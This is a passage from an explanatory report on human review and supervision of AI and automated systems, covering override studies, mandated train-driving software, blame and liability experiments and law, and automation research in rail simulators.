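The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them used models like today's. If the pattern still holds, adding a person now makes results worse on more tasks, because models have overtaken people at more of them. Still, "the better of the two" is a demanding benchmark for an organisation that doesn't yet know whether the person or the model performs better.

### Judges who override a risk score

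An average can also hide a few people who override well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

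All these judges had the authority to override the algorithm and used it, which changed real decisions. Most judges' overrides made decisions less accurate. An organisation with similar results might let the algorithm decide more cases, or allow overrides only by people with a good record. It would need many decisions from each person to tell skill from luck.

Outcomes are hard to use in a study like this because the decision determines which ones can be observed. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. The researchers therefore compared judges who had received similar defendants more or less by chance. Other organisations can make the same comparison by assigning cases to reviewers at random.

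### Experience helps up to a point

The most experienced people may not make the best reviewers. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury studied company IT support workers who resolved some problems with their usual system and others with a tool that listed the most likely solutions. Only workers with a moderate amount of experience resolved significantly more problems with the tool than without it.

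Both the least and the most experienced workers tended to ignore correct advice. The novices seemed unable to tell whether the advice was good. The veterans were best able to judge it, but in interviews they said they understood the company's complicated systems better than the tool did. They also felt more accountable for anything that went wrong if they accepted its advice.

This complicates the finding that very experienced radiologists resisted wrong mammogram ratings best. Experience can make people follow wrong advice less often (a lower fW), but in a different job it can also make them follow right advice less often (a lower fR). An organisation that selects reviewers by seniority should therefore measure both rates. If veterans reject good advice because they expect to be blamed, more training in the task won't help, but changing who is responsible for an accepted recommendation might.

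### Compulsory guidance on American freight railways

People can lose the freedom to decline a system's help even when its software hasn't changed. American freight railways use two fuel-saving systems, LEADER and Trip Optimizer. Trip Optimizer can advise the driver on throttle and brake settings or apply them itself. On 4 February 2016, a drivers' union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, asked the Federal Railroad Administration, the rail safety regulator, for an emergency order to stop railways from making drivers use and rely on the two systems.

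In the letter, printed in its *Locomotive Engineers & Trainmen News* (2016), BLET wrote that it "might be able to excuse" the distraction if the systems were only advisory, but that Union Pacific and BNSF required drivers to obey the prompts under threat of discipline. A second union, SMART-TD, had sent a similar request in January. Its *SMART TD opposes auto control systems in FRA letter* argues that using the systems isn't a safety task and can distract crews from tasks that are.

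According to BLET, drivers risked punishment whether they suspended the system or left it on. They had to report the details of every suspension. Some crew members had been thrown from their seats when the slack between wagons ran in or out, yet they hesitated to switch the system off for fear of discipline. Drivers could also be disciplined for failing to take over when the system missed a signal or a speed restriction. The union complained that nobody had trained drivers to recognise when a prompt was wrong.

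Union Pacific had described the arrangement differently in an earlier filing with the FRA, which the union's letter quotes. The railway said that Trip Optimizer offers the driver guidance and that automatic control begins when the driver selects it. It classed the system as a "non-vital business function", separate from the equipment that keeps trains safe.

There is a business case for requiring drivers to use the system, though the filing contains no defence of the requirement. The system saves fuel only when it is on, and the German study shows how often drivers ignore advice when they are free to. General Electric, the manufacturer at the time, also advertised that Trip Optimizer reduced differences between drivers and made trains less likely to break apart. These are good reasons to have drivers use the system on most journeys, but much weaker reasons to discipline someone for switching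 it off when the train is handling badly.

The railways' own staff confirm that use was compulsory. A manager at CSX, another large railway, testified that drivers had to use Trip Optimizer wherever it was installed, according to an arbitration award attached to a later filing (BLET, 2025). At BNSF, a manager of locomotive technology wrote that after a coming software update, drivers would be "required to continue operating in auto control" in a situation that had previously limited its use (Males, 2017).

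One of the CSX cases shows how losing one condition can weaken another. In January 2014, Trip Optimizer kept a train within every speed restriction for about 230 miles. Then a software fault removed a 25 mph restriction from its screen, and the train didn't slow down. The driver, who had been sounding the horn for people working near the track, saw the trackside sign, noticed his speed and took over. He was allowed to override the system, but he had too little time left to slow the train enough, and it entered the restricted section at 42 mph. CSX suspended him for 65 days, but the arbitration board overturned the suspension.

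The union renewed its request to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) in May 2016, after federal investigators had ruled on the cause of a fatal Amtrak derailment (Progressive Railroading, *BLET calls for FRA action, two-person crews in aftermath of Amtrak derailment*, 2016). The FRA had apparently not issued the order by then, and the systems stayed in use. According to SMART-TD (2025), three of the country's four largest freight railways use Trip Optimizer. In November 2024, CSX asked the FRA to approve a version that also controls the air brakes, and the FRA invited public comments (*CSX Transportation, Inc. Petition for Approval of Product Safety Plan*). CSX expects the new version to cut fuel use and emissions, but SMART-TD objects that it would turn drivers into "screen monitors".

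Requiring drivers to report their overrides could show a railway where its software fails. Without these reports, the railway would have to guess at drivers' reasons, as the German researchers did. But drivers will report honestly, or override at all, only if they can do so without being penalised. To check, a company can compare how it treats people after a mistaken override with how it treats them after they accept mistaken advice. It can also drop the reporting requirement for a random group and see whether they override more often, and whether the extra overrides are good ones.

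### Stopping, answering once and taking part throughout

Even a free and competent person can change only what the system's design lets them change. Chiodo and colleagues classify designs with an idea from computability theory, which studies what programs can compute. They treat the system as a program that can pause to ask an outside source, called an oracle, a question. Here the oracle is a person. A question is "real" if different answers can lead to different possible results, and being able to halt the program doesn't make a question real.

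In trivial monitoring, the person answers no real questions and can only stop the program or let it finish. If it finishes, the result is the same whoever was watching. In endpoint action, the program does its work, then the person answers one real question and the program outputs that answer. In involved interaction, the person answers more than one question, possibly with no fixed limit, and the program continues its calculation after each answer. In mathematical terms, the three are a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction.

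Their example is a route planner. Under trivial monitoring, it offers the driver one route to accept or reject. Under endpoint action, it offers several, and the driver picks one. Under involved interaction, the driver helps decide the destination, the timing, the kind of route and the number of stops as the plan develops.

The formal type doesn't show how much a real person can handle. A planner that asks 20 yes-or-no questions could in principle ask just one by listing a route for every combination of answers, but that list would have 2^20 entries, or more than a million. Chiodo and colleagues give this example and point out that people don't behave like abstract oracles.

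The type also depends on how much one counts as a single decision. If an advisory system recommends 90 km/h and a train driver chooses 80, that choice alone looks like endpoint action. Over the whole journey, the driver's role is involved interaction, because each choice changes the train's position and therefore the next recommendation. A manager who can approve or block an AI agent's payments, but not change the amount or the recipient, is doing trivial monitoring however many payments the agent submits.

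Despite its name, trivial monitoring can prevent serious harm when stopping is safe. It also demands less of the person, who has to recognise that something is wrong but doesn't have to know the right answer. It is a poor choice when stopping is dangerous, as it could be halfway through a medical procedure.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety because people can contribute their knowledge and values at several points, and can learn something about what the program is doing from each question. But people may not achieve that potential. The radiologists made worse decisions in some cases because they had seen the tool's output, and a person who has to answer 20 questions may click through some of them without thinking.

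It can also be hard to tell from outside which type a system is, since a program may request a person's opinion and then not use it. An organisation can check by rerunning stored cases with different human answers. If the result never changes, the person's judgement isn't affecting the decisions.

### When human review protects a faulty system

Some critics argue that human review can even do harm by making a bad system acceptable. Suppose people object to a system because it makes serious mistakes, and the organisation responds by having a member of staff approve each decision. If that person has too little time or authority to correct much, most of the mistakes continue, but the objection loses force because the organisation can point to a human decision in every case. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a person in the loop can end up protecting the system instead of the public, taking the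 blame while the faulty system stays in use.

BLET's complaint about the "non-vital" label is similar. Officially, the driver ran the train and the software served a business purpose, which the union believed shielded it from safety regulation. But drivers had to let the software operate the throttle and brakes.

In the experiments, people who reviewed advice often missed its errors, which supports the first half of this argument. The second half, that faulty systems stay in use longer when a person signs off on their decisions, rests on reasoning and individual cases because none of these studies measured it.

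Catching some errors is better than catching none if the system will be used regardless and the reviewers don't reject too many good recommendations. Defenders of human review can make this argument, but it doesn't answer the critics when the system was approved because human review was promised.

Human review also serves purposes other than accuracy. Someone refused a benefit may want a person to hear about their unusual circumstances, explain the decision and change it if necessary. This is a good reason to have a human decision-maker with real authority, though one may not be needed for every case. An organisation could offer a full review to anyone who asks, using the time it now spends on quick approvals. However, people who don't know about a mistake won't ask for a review.

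Reviewers can also provide the evidence needed to repair or withdraw a system, but only if someone acts on what they report. An organisation that removes them may stop hearing about the system's errors. The CSX driver phoned his manager during the trip to report the vanished speed restriction. Five months later, Trip Optimizer failed to slow another CSX train for a restriction, and the driver of that train entered a 10 mph zone at up to 23 mph.

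The critics' argument is strongest when an organisation approves a system because people will review its output, but nobody has tested that review. To avoid this, an organisation can first assess the system as if it acted alone, then credit the reviewers only with the corrections they have been shown to make. In the worked example, the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 10, so the organisation still has to justify the other 40 errors and the 95 good recommendations that the reviewers rejected.

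## Settle who is blamed and who is liable

Whether an AI system advises or acts directly also affects who is held responsible for mistakes. The public, the employer and the courts may disagree about who that should be.

Suppose the driver who trusts the outdated display takes the junction at 90 km/h, above the temporary limit of 80. The train lurches and a passenger breaks an arm. Newspapers may blame the driver, who was at the controls. The train company may suspend the driver, or accept that the notice about the limit was easy to miss. The passenger will probably claim compensation from the company, which never entered the temporary limit into the display's data.

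In experiments, people blame someone more for an AI system's mistake if that person could in principle have taken control, even if it was impossible in practice. For systems that act without supervision, some recent laws instead hold the company behind the system responsible. When a system only advises or needs supervision, the person using or supervising it usually remains responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

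*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest the controls can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the staff inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The staff had made the accident worse, but managers had kept the plant running for weeks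 despite a troublesome pipe and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

Technical standards can also put blame on the operator. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after its autopilot handed control to the pilots. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still worked correctly by that standard, so only the pilot can be at fault.

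In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's original automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

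Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians had no sign of a fault except patients' reports of pain, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced them to the software. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a well-publicised accident. The operator's position also matters, since the staff at Three Mile Island, unlike the Therac-25 technicians, knew that something was wrong.

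Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is. The people blamed had also made real mistakes, which makes it hard to say how much of the blame was unfair. Experiments can separate these factors by changing only one detail of a story.

### Experiments on blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but if a human and a machine both made errors, they blamed the human more. This result fits the Uber crash, where the software and the safety driver both failed, but it doesn't show that people blame the human whatever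 happened.

People also blame a person more for an AI's mistake if that person had the option to take control, even if nobody used it. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found this effect even when the person had no time or ability to take over. In one of their experiments, described in Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024), 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerved into traffic in 2035 and severely hurt two people. Half of them learned that the car had a manual mode, which its owner had chosen not to use, and they condemned the owner more than the other half did. The researchers found the same pattern with a surgical robot, an AI that read X-rays and an AI that picked shares.

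The effect also appeared when participants knew that the AI made fewer mistakes than people. A manual mode made participants more likely to think that the user had helped cause the accident and could have prevented it, but they still held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the user. These stories therefore support only a weaker version of Elish's argument, in which a manual mode moves some of the blame to the user but not most of it.

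People still want the option to drive manually. When 97 Americans chose between two autonomous cars, most preferred the one with a manual mode, even though it cost 10% more and the car drove better by itself.

People may even take more responsibility themselves when their partner is an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. They asked participants to read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, with no sign of which member caused it. Participants rated one human member's responsibility from 0 to 100, and the rating was 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI rather than a person. In one experiment, participants who imagined themselves in the role rated their own responsibility at 56 on average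 with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to autonomy. People see an AI as confined to the role others gave it, so they see the human as the one who could have questioned the decision. Measurements of perceived autonomy fitted this explanation, while measurements of how much of a mind people thought the AI had did not. But the experiments all used bank loans, and the participants had nothing to lose by accepting responsibility. Someone facing dismissal might be less willing to accept it.

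An organisation that adds a manual override to a system should therefore check that people can use it in time. If they can't, the override increases the blame they receive without giving them more control. A written statement that the user isn't responsible while the system acts might reduce that blame, though none of these experiments tested one.

### Why following poor advice can be the safer choice

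When an AI system advises a person, the advice can be right or wrong, and the person can follow or decline it. The organisation wants the right decision, but the person also has to consider how others will judge the choice.

| Case | Result | Likely consequence for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | Good | Little blame or credit |
| Wrong advice, followed | Harm | Some blame, but the advice is an excuse |
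| Right advice, declined | Harm | More blame, for going against the system |
| Wrong advice, declined | Good | Perhaps a penalty for departing from the advice |

Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam. Decision-makers could follow an AI recommendation or use their own judgement, and managers then set their bonuses. Managers gave smaller bonuses to those who departed from the recommendation, even when this led to a better result. According to the press release distributed by ResponseSource, some managers could see all the recommendations, while others saw one or none.

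The press release concludes that many organisations rely too much on AI, but a laboratory experiment can't establish that. It also gives no figures for the bonus cuts, so the penalty may have been small. But even a small penalty could matter to someone who is unsure whether the advice is wrong.

The best evidence on the two cases that end in harm comes from studies of medical negligence. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked American adults to imagine themselves as jurors. A doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer had consulted an AI system about the dose of a drug. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient, so the doctor had either followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice.

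In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with Americans and extended it to Germans, including physicians. German courts usually appoint independent medical experts and give their opinions great weight, so the physicians' views may matter more there than a jury's would.

The table shows how reasonable participants found the doctor's decision, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable).

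| Treatment given | Advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Wrong, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Right, declined | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Wrong, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Right, declined | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, an evident misprint.

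When the treatment and the harm were the same, every group rated a doctor who followed wrong advice as more reasonable than one who declined right advice. In 2020, the difference was 1.22 points, whether the treatment was standard or nonstandard. By 2023, it had fallen to 0.42 among Americans, perhaps because attitudes had changed or the samples differed. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant for nonstandard treatment among the general public or for standard treatment among physicians.

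Participants judged a short written story, without hearing the opposing expert witnesses of an American trial. Most found the doctor's decision fairly reasonable whatever it was, so a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean the doctor would lose a lawsuit. But the ratings suggest that following the advice offers some protection if the patient comes to harm.

As an invented example, suppose an operator expects a personal penalty of 2 for following wrong advice, 6 for declining right advice and 1 for declining wrong advice. If the operator thinks the advice is wrong with probability q, the expected penalty is 2q for following it and 6(1−q) + q for declining it. Declining is better for the operator only when q is above 6/7, or about 86%. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the organisation would want the operator to decline whenever q is above 50%. When q is between 50% and 86%, a self-interested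 operator therefore follows advice that is probably wrong.

In general, let a be the personal cost of following wrong advice, b the cost of declining right advice and c the cost of declining wrong advice. The operator gains by declining only when

q > b ÷ (a + b − c).

If c is as large as a, this threshold is at least 100%, so people never gain by declining. If a wrong act harms the organisation by W and a needless override harms it by N, the organisation wants people to decline when q > N ÷ (W + N). The two thresholds are equal only if b ÷ (a − c) equals N ÷ W.

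For example, if a wrong payment did ten times as much harm as a needless delay, the organisation would want its staff to stop any payment with more than a 9% chance of being wrong. But given the personal consequences above, staff would let payments through until that chance reached 86%.

Blame can also bias people against accepting advice. The experienced IT workers in Allen and Choudhury's study felt more accountable for mistakes if they had accepted the tool's advice. Suppose a person faces a penalty of 6 for following wrong advice, 2 for declining right advice and none for declining wrong advice. It is then in their interest to decline whenever q, the chance that the advice is wrong, exceeds 25%, so they will reject much advice that is probably right. American freight drivers had reason to fear both mistakes, since their companies could discipline them for switching the system off and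 for failing to take over from it.

A system usually logs each override, so a manager can easily question it, whereas an accepted error can go unseen among thousands of accepted recommendations. Even if the official penalties are equal, a person may therefore be less likely to be penalized for following wrong advice than for overriding correct advice.

Designers can allow for this behaviour. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models people who face consequences, such as an audit or a backlash, for departing from a recommendation, and who therefore follow the advice too often. If the consequences of declining a recommendation get worse, the system should make that recommendation less often. For instance, if doctors are afraid to decline a recommended test, the system should recommend tests only when the case for them is stronger. The paper also proposes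 withholding information when the algorithm is least certain what to do.

Changing the penalties deals with the cause. Before learning what the AI recommended, a manager can assess a decision from what the person knew at the time. The organisation can also stop penalising people for overrides that prove right, which in the first example lowers the operator's threshold from 86% to 75%. To lower it to 50%, the organisation would also have to penalise both kinds of mistake equally.

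### When an automatic train misses a person

When a driverless train fails to detect someone on the track, the public may judge the detection system because there is no driver to blame. They may also expect the system to do more than its designers intended.

In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), people rated a simulated AI that highlighted anyone it detected near railway tracks. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants each saw 48 sequences of ten images. The AI sometimes missed a person, either one who was hard to see or one in plain sight. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well it had done its job. An instruction video had told them that the AI only detected people and couldn't assess whether anyone might step onto the track.

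The strongest influence on the ratings was where people were in relation to the tracks, which the AI could not take into account. Other influences included how plausible a mistake was and how many images it affected.

It makes sense to judge the whole train this way, since missing someone on the rails is far more dangerous than missing someone on a platform. But applying the same judgement to the detector mixes two tasks, detecting people and assessing danger, which different parts of the system may perform. Auditors could avoid this by scoring the two separately. Müller measured ratings of performance, which may differ from the blame people would assign after a death. Even so, a train company shouldn't expect the public to accept that a detector met its specification if it missed someone on the track.

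### Investigating accidents without blame

British railways separate the investigation of causes from the question of who was at fault, which gives people less reason to hide their mistakes.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), an independent public body, investigates accidents to prevent others or reduce their consequences. It says its purpose isn't "to establish blame or liability", in a statement quoted in *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025). Hunter and colleagues interviewed eight people with experience as drivers, route designers or union safety staff, and report that the industry takes great care not to blame individuals after an incident. The interviewees who had designed routes were particularly interested in how RAIB investigations lead to small changes in the rules.

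A no-blame investigation doesn't give anyone immunity. The police and the rail regulator carry out their own inquiries and can prosecute, and an employer can still discipline a driver. Keeping the investigation separate from these processes protects the people who give evidence to it. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch, for example, normally keeps witness statements confidential unless a court orders their release.

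Eight interviews can't show how much this arrangement improves safety, but an organisation that uses AI can copy it cheaply. One team can collect reports of wrong advice and mistaken overrides and use them to fix the system, while managers who decide on discipline can't see the reports. The organisation would still need an exception for deliberate harm. It should also tell staff in advance what the team may have to disclose, because a promise of confidentiality doesn't override a court order.

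### Liability when a system advises

On British railways, a driver who follows a driver advisory system has the same legal duties as one who drives without it, including obeying signals and speed limits. If the driver's negligence injures a passenger, the train company normally has to pay, because employers are liable for harm that their staff negligently cause at work.

Criminal law applies separately to a company and its employees. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a company must protect its staff and the public as far as is reasonably practicable, and employees must take reasonable care for the safety of others. In November 2016, a tram in Croydon, south London, took a bend at 73 km/h where the limit was 20 km/h and overturned, killing seven passengers. The tram had no equipment to slow it automatically. The rail regulator prosecuted the driver, the company that employed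 him and Transport for London. A jury acquitted the driver in 2023. The company and Transport for London pleaded guilty and received fines of £4 million and £10 million respectively.

The Croydon case bears on whether AI systems should advise or act, although it involved no AI. A company can't meet its duty just by telling a driver to be careful if it could reasonably have done more to control the risk. For a risk like excessive speed, the company may need to install equipment that acts directly.

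American medical law gives an even more central role to the professional who receives the advice. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a prescription drug's manufacturer can normally meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, who are then responsible for applying the warning. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that the doctrine works differently when AI assists a doctor than when it advises patients directly. They cite a test in which ChatGPT wrongly reported no interaction between the antiviral Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart drug.

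Etkin and Joralemon are more concerned about ordinary malpractice law, which they think may require clinicians to ask patients whether an AI has given them prescribing advice. A doctor could then be liable for failing to catch a mistake in advice the doctor never saw. So when a company's AI advises the public directly, professionals may share the liability even if they don't use AI themselves.

### Liability when a system acts

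Automatic driving doesn't remove the train company's duties. At GoA2, a driver watches the track and can still be at fault for failing to respond to a danger. At GoA4, no driver is on board, so responsibility for a collision falls on the companies that run, maintain and supply the system, or on staff who control trains remotely.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator deals with the company that obtained the authorisation. The immunity ends if the car signals for the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. It also doesn't cover duties unrelated to driving, such as having insurance.

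An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. The insurer pays the victims of an accident caused by a car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Victims therefore don't have to prove who was at fault before they are paid. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the full system for self-driving vehicles in the second half of 2027.

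Drivers have no such immunity when they use a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision, even if it steers and brakes. They may be doing little more than the user of a self-driving car, but they have much greater legal responsibility.

An American case shows how a court can divide liability for such a system. In 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on went through a junction in Florida and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it, with his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

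The jury found the driver twice as much at fault as Tesla and set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict. The verdict binds only the parties to the case, but it shows that a manufacturer can't rely on shifting all the liability to drivers by warning them to stay attentive.

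The jury's division of fault also resembles the results of Awad and colleagues, in that both the driver and the system had failed and the driver received the larger share. As the punitive damages show, the party more at fault may not pay the most.

### Product liability and required oversight in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the software advises or acts. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it where the claimant shows that it is likely.

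The directive also limits a manufacturer's ability to shift liability onto the operator. If a defective system and a third party's mistake together injure someone, the mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. For example, a manufacturer couldn't reduce its liability to an injured patient by arguing that the doctor should have rejected the system's advice. It might still recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law. But a court can reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault.

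These rules cover death, injury, and some damage to property and data. They don't cover purely financial losses, so someone who loses money because an AI wrongly refused a loan would need to rely on another law.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for overseeing high-risk AI systems before anything goes wrong. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

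Switching a system from direct action to advice doesn't necessarily avoid these duties. A system used for one of the listed purposes can fall outside the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. A system that recommends which job applicants to reject clearly does influence decisions materially, even if a manager makes the final choice.

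These duties mostly don't apply directly to railway safety systems. The Act leaves those systems to EU rail legislation, whose new technical rules must take the Act's oversight requirements into account. A train company therefore has to look to rail law for the role of the driver or remote supervisor.

Even where the AI Act applies in full, it doesn't require overseers to catch a minimum share of the system's errors, so someone with the required training and authority could still miss most of them.

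## Check whether anyone can supervise a system that acts

When a system advises, a person makes each decision, but someone supervising a system that acts may have nothing to do for hours, then have only seconds to notice a fault, understand it and take over. The evidence that people can do this reliably is weak. In one simulator study, some people took about two minutes to respond to a fault. The simulation in a major European report on trains that drive themselves under a driver's supervision didn't test a takeover.

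### Why watching is harder than deciding

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they can specify, and leave people to watch the machine and handle everything else. Bainbridge argued that this also removes much of what prepares people to handle those remaining tasks.

One difficulty is that people struggle to stay attentive. Bainbridge cited laboratory research in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened. A driver who has seen automatic train operation (ATO) slow the train correctly for 500 junctions has little reason to watch closely at the next one.

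People who control something by hand also keep track of what it is doing and what will happen next. Researchers call this situation awareness, and someone who has only been watching may have to build it from scratch. Bainbridge noted that workers in manually run plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a driver who has to take over from ATO at a junction doesn't have that time.

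Driving skill also fades without practice. An experienced driver who spends years supervising may lose it, and a new driver may never acquire it. Yet a takeover usually happens because something is wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary driving.

Bainbridge argued mainly from industrial experience, but Budzyń and colleagues have since measured a loss of skill in medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), they studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval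 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. The AI only advised, and the doctors still carried out every examination. If the AI caused the fall, limiting a system to advice doesn't guarantee that people keep their skills.

### Advice and automatic driving in the same simulator

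In the 1990s, two experiments for the US rail safety regulator used versions of the same high-speed train simulator, developed for the Department of Transportation's Volpe Center. One experiment gave drivers better information and advice, and the other automated the driving. Each had 12 participants, mostly or entirely university students, who learned to drive the simulated train in a few hours. This makes them weak evidence about professional drivers, but together they allow a comparison of advice and direct action in very similar tasks.

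Askey and Sheridan (1996), in *Human Factors Phase II*, tested three displays. The basic one resembled a conventional high-speed cab. The second also showed the signals and speed limits ahead, over a distance longer than the train needed to stop, and predicted how the train's speed would change if the driver braked or left the controls alone. The third added a recommended speed, calculated to save energy and keep to the timetable.

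The emergency test changed the signals without warning while the train was cruising at 240 km/h. Participants took 8.6 seconds on average to react with the basic display (about 570 metres of travel) and 1.4 seconds with either of the others (93 metres). With the basic display, two of the 12 participants passed a red signal and six more needed the emergency brake to avoid it. With the other two displays, nobody passed a red signal, and only one participant, who was using the second display, used the emergency brake.

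Adding a recommended speed didn't make reactions any faster, so the improvement in safety came from showing what lay ahead. The recommendation did help with efficiency, reducing a combined measure of energy use and lateness by 11% compared with the basic display. The 5% reduction without it was not statistically significant.

In the other experiment, reported in *Human Factors Phase III* (Lanzilotta and Sheridan, 2005), each participant drove for three hours in each of three modes. In manual mode, the participant controlled the speed. With partial automation, the participant had cruise control and a system that stopped the train at stations. With full automation, an autopilot did all the normal driving and the participant only watched for problems. The researchers wanted to know whether people with less driving to do would monitor the train better or become bored.

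The table gives the average time that participants took to respond correctly to three kinds of fault, with the slowest response in brackets.

| Fault | Manual | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of brake pressure | 22.8 s (61.9) | 32.7 s (119.2) | 22.0 s (78.1) |
| Motor failure | 11.4 s (78.7) | 20.1 s (122.6) | 12.7 s (38.6) |
| Car stuck on a crossing | 4.1 s (14.8) | 4.1 s (14.8) | 5.1 s (17.4) |

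Response times to the brake and motor faults varied significantly more under partial automation. Lanzilotta and Sheridan think this was because people using cruise control had to watch the line for places where the speed should change, while these faults appeared only on the instrument panel. With the autopilot, people no longer had to watch for those places. If they are right, the effect of automation on attention depends on which tasks it leaves to the person, and automating more of the job can sometimes help.

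But the researchers didn't track eye movements, and if people had looked outside more, they should have noticed stuck cars sooner, but they didn't. The statistical test is also sensitive to a few extreme values, and the data contain some very slow responses.

Nine of the 12 participants said they were least aware of the situation under full automation, although they responded about as quickly as in manual mode. Half of the 12 still liked full automation best. An organisation therefore can't rely on supervisors' own impressions to judge how well they would respond.

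The experiment may also make supervision look easier than it is. Participants faced four to eight faults in each three-hour session, or one every 22 to 45 minutes, and earned bonuses for responding well. A supervisor who sees one serious fault a year has much less reason to stay alert.

The response times from the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because a changed signal is easier to notice than a falling pressure gauge. But better information cut reaction times by more than 80%, while automating the driving didn't make responses measurably faster for any fault. Askey and Sheridan suggested automating station stops, which demanded the most visual attention, and giving the driver information and advice for the rest of the journey.

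### Freight drivers and Trip Optimizer

Some American freight railways require drivers to use Trip Optimizer, a fuel-saving system that drives for only part of the journey. Drivers have to switch between supervising and driving, and know which they should be doing.

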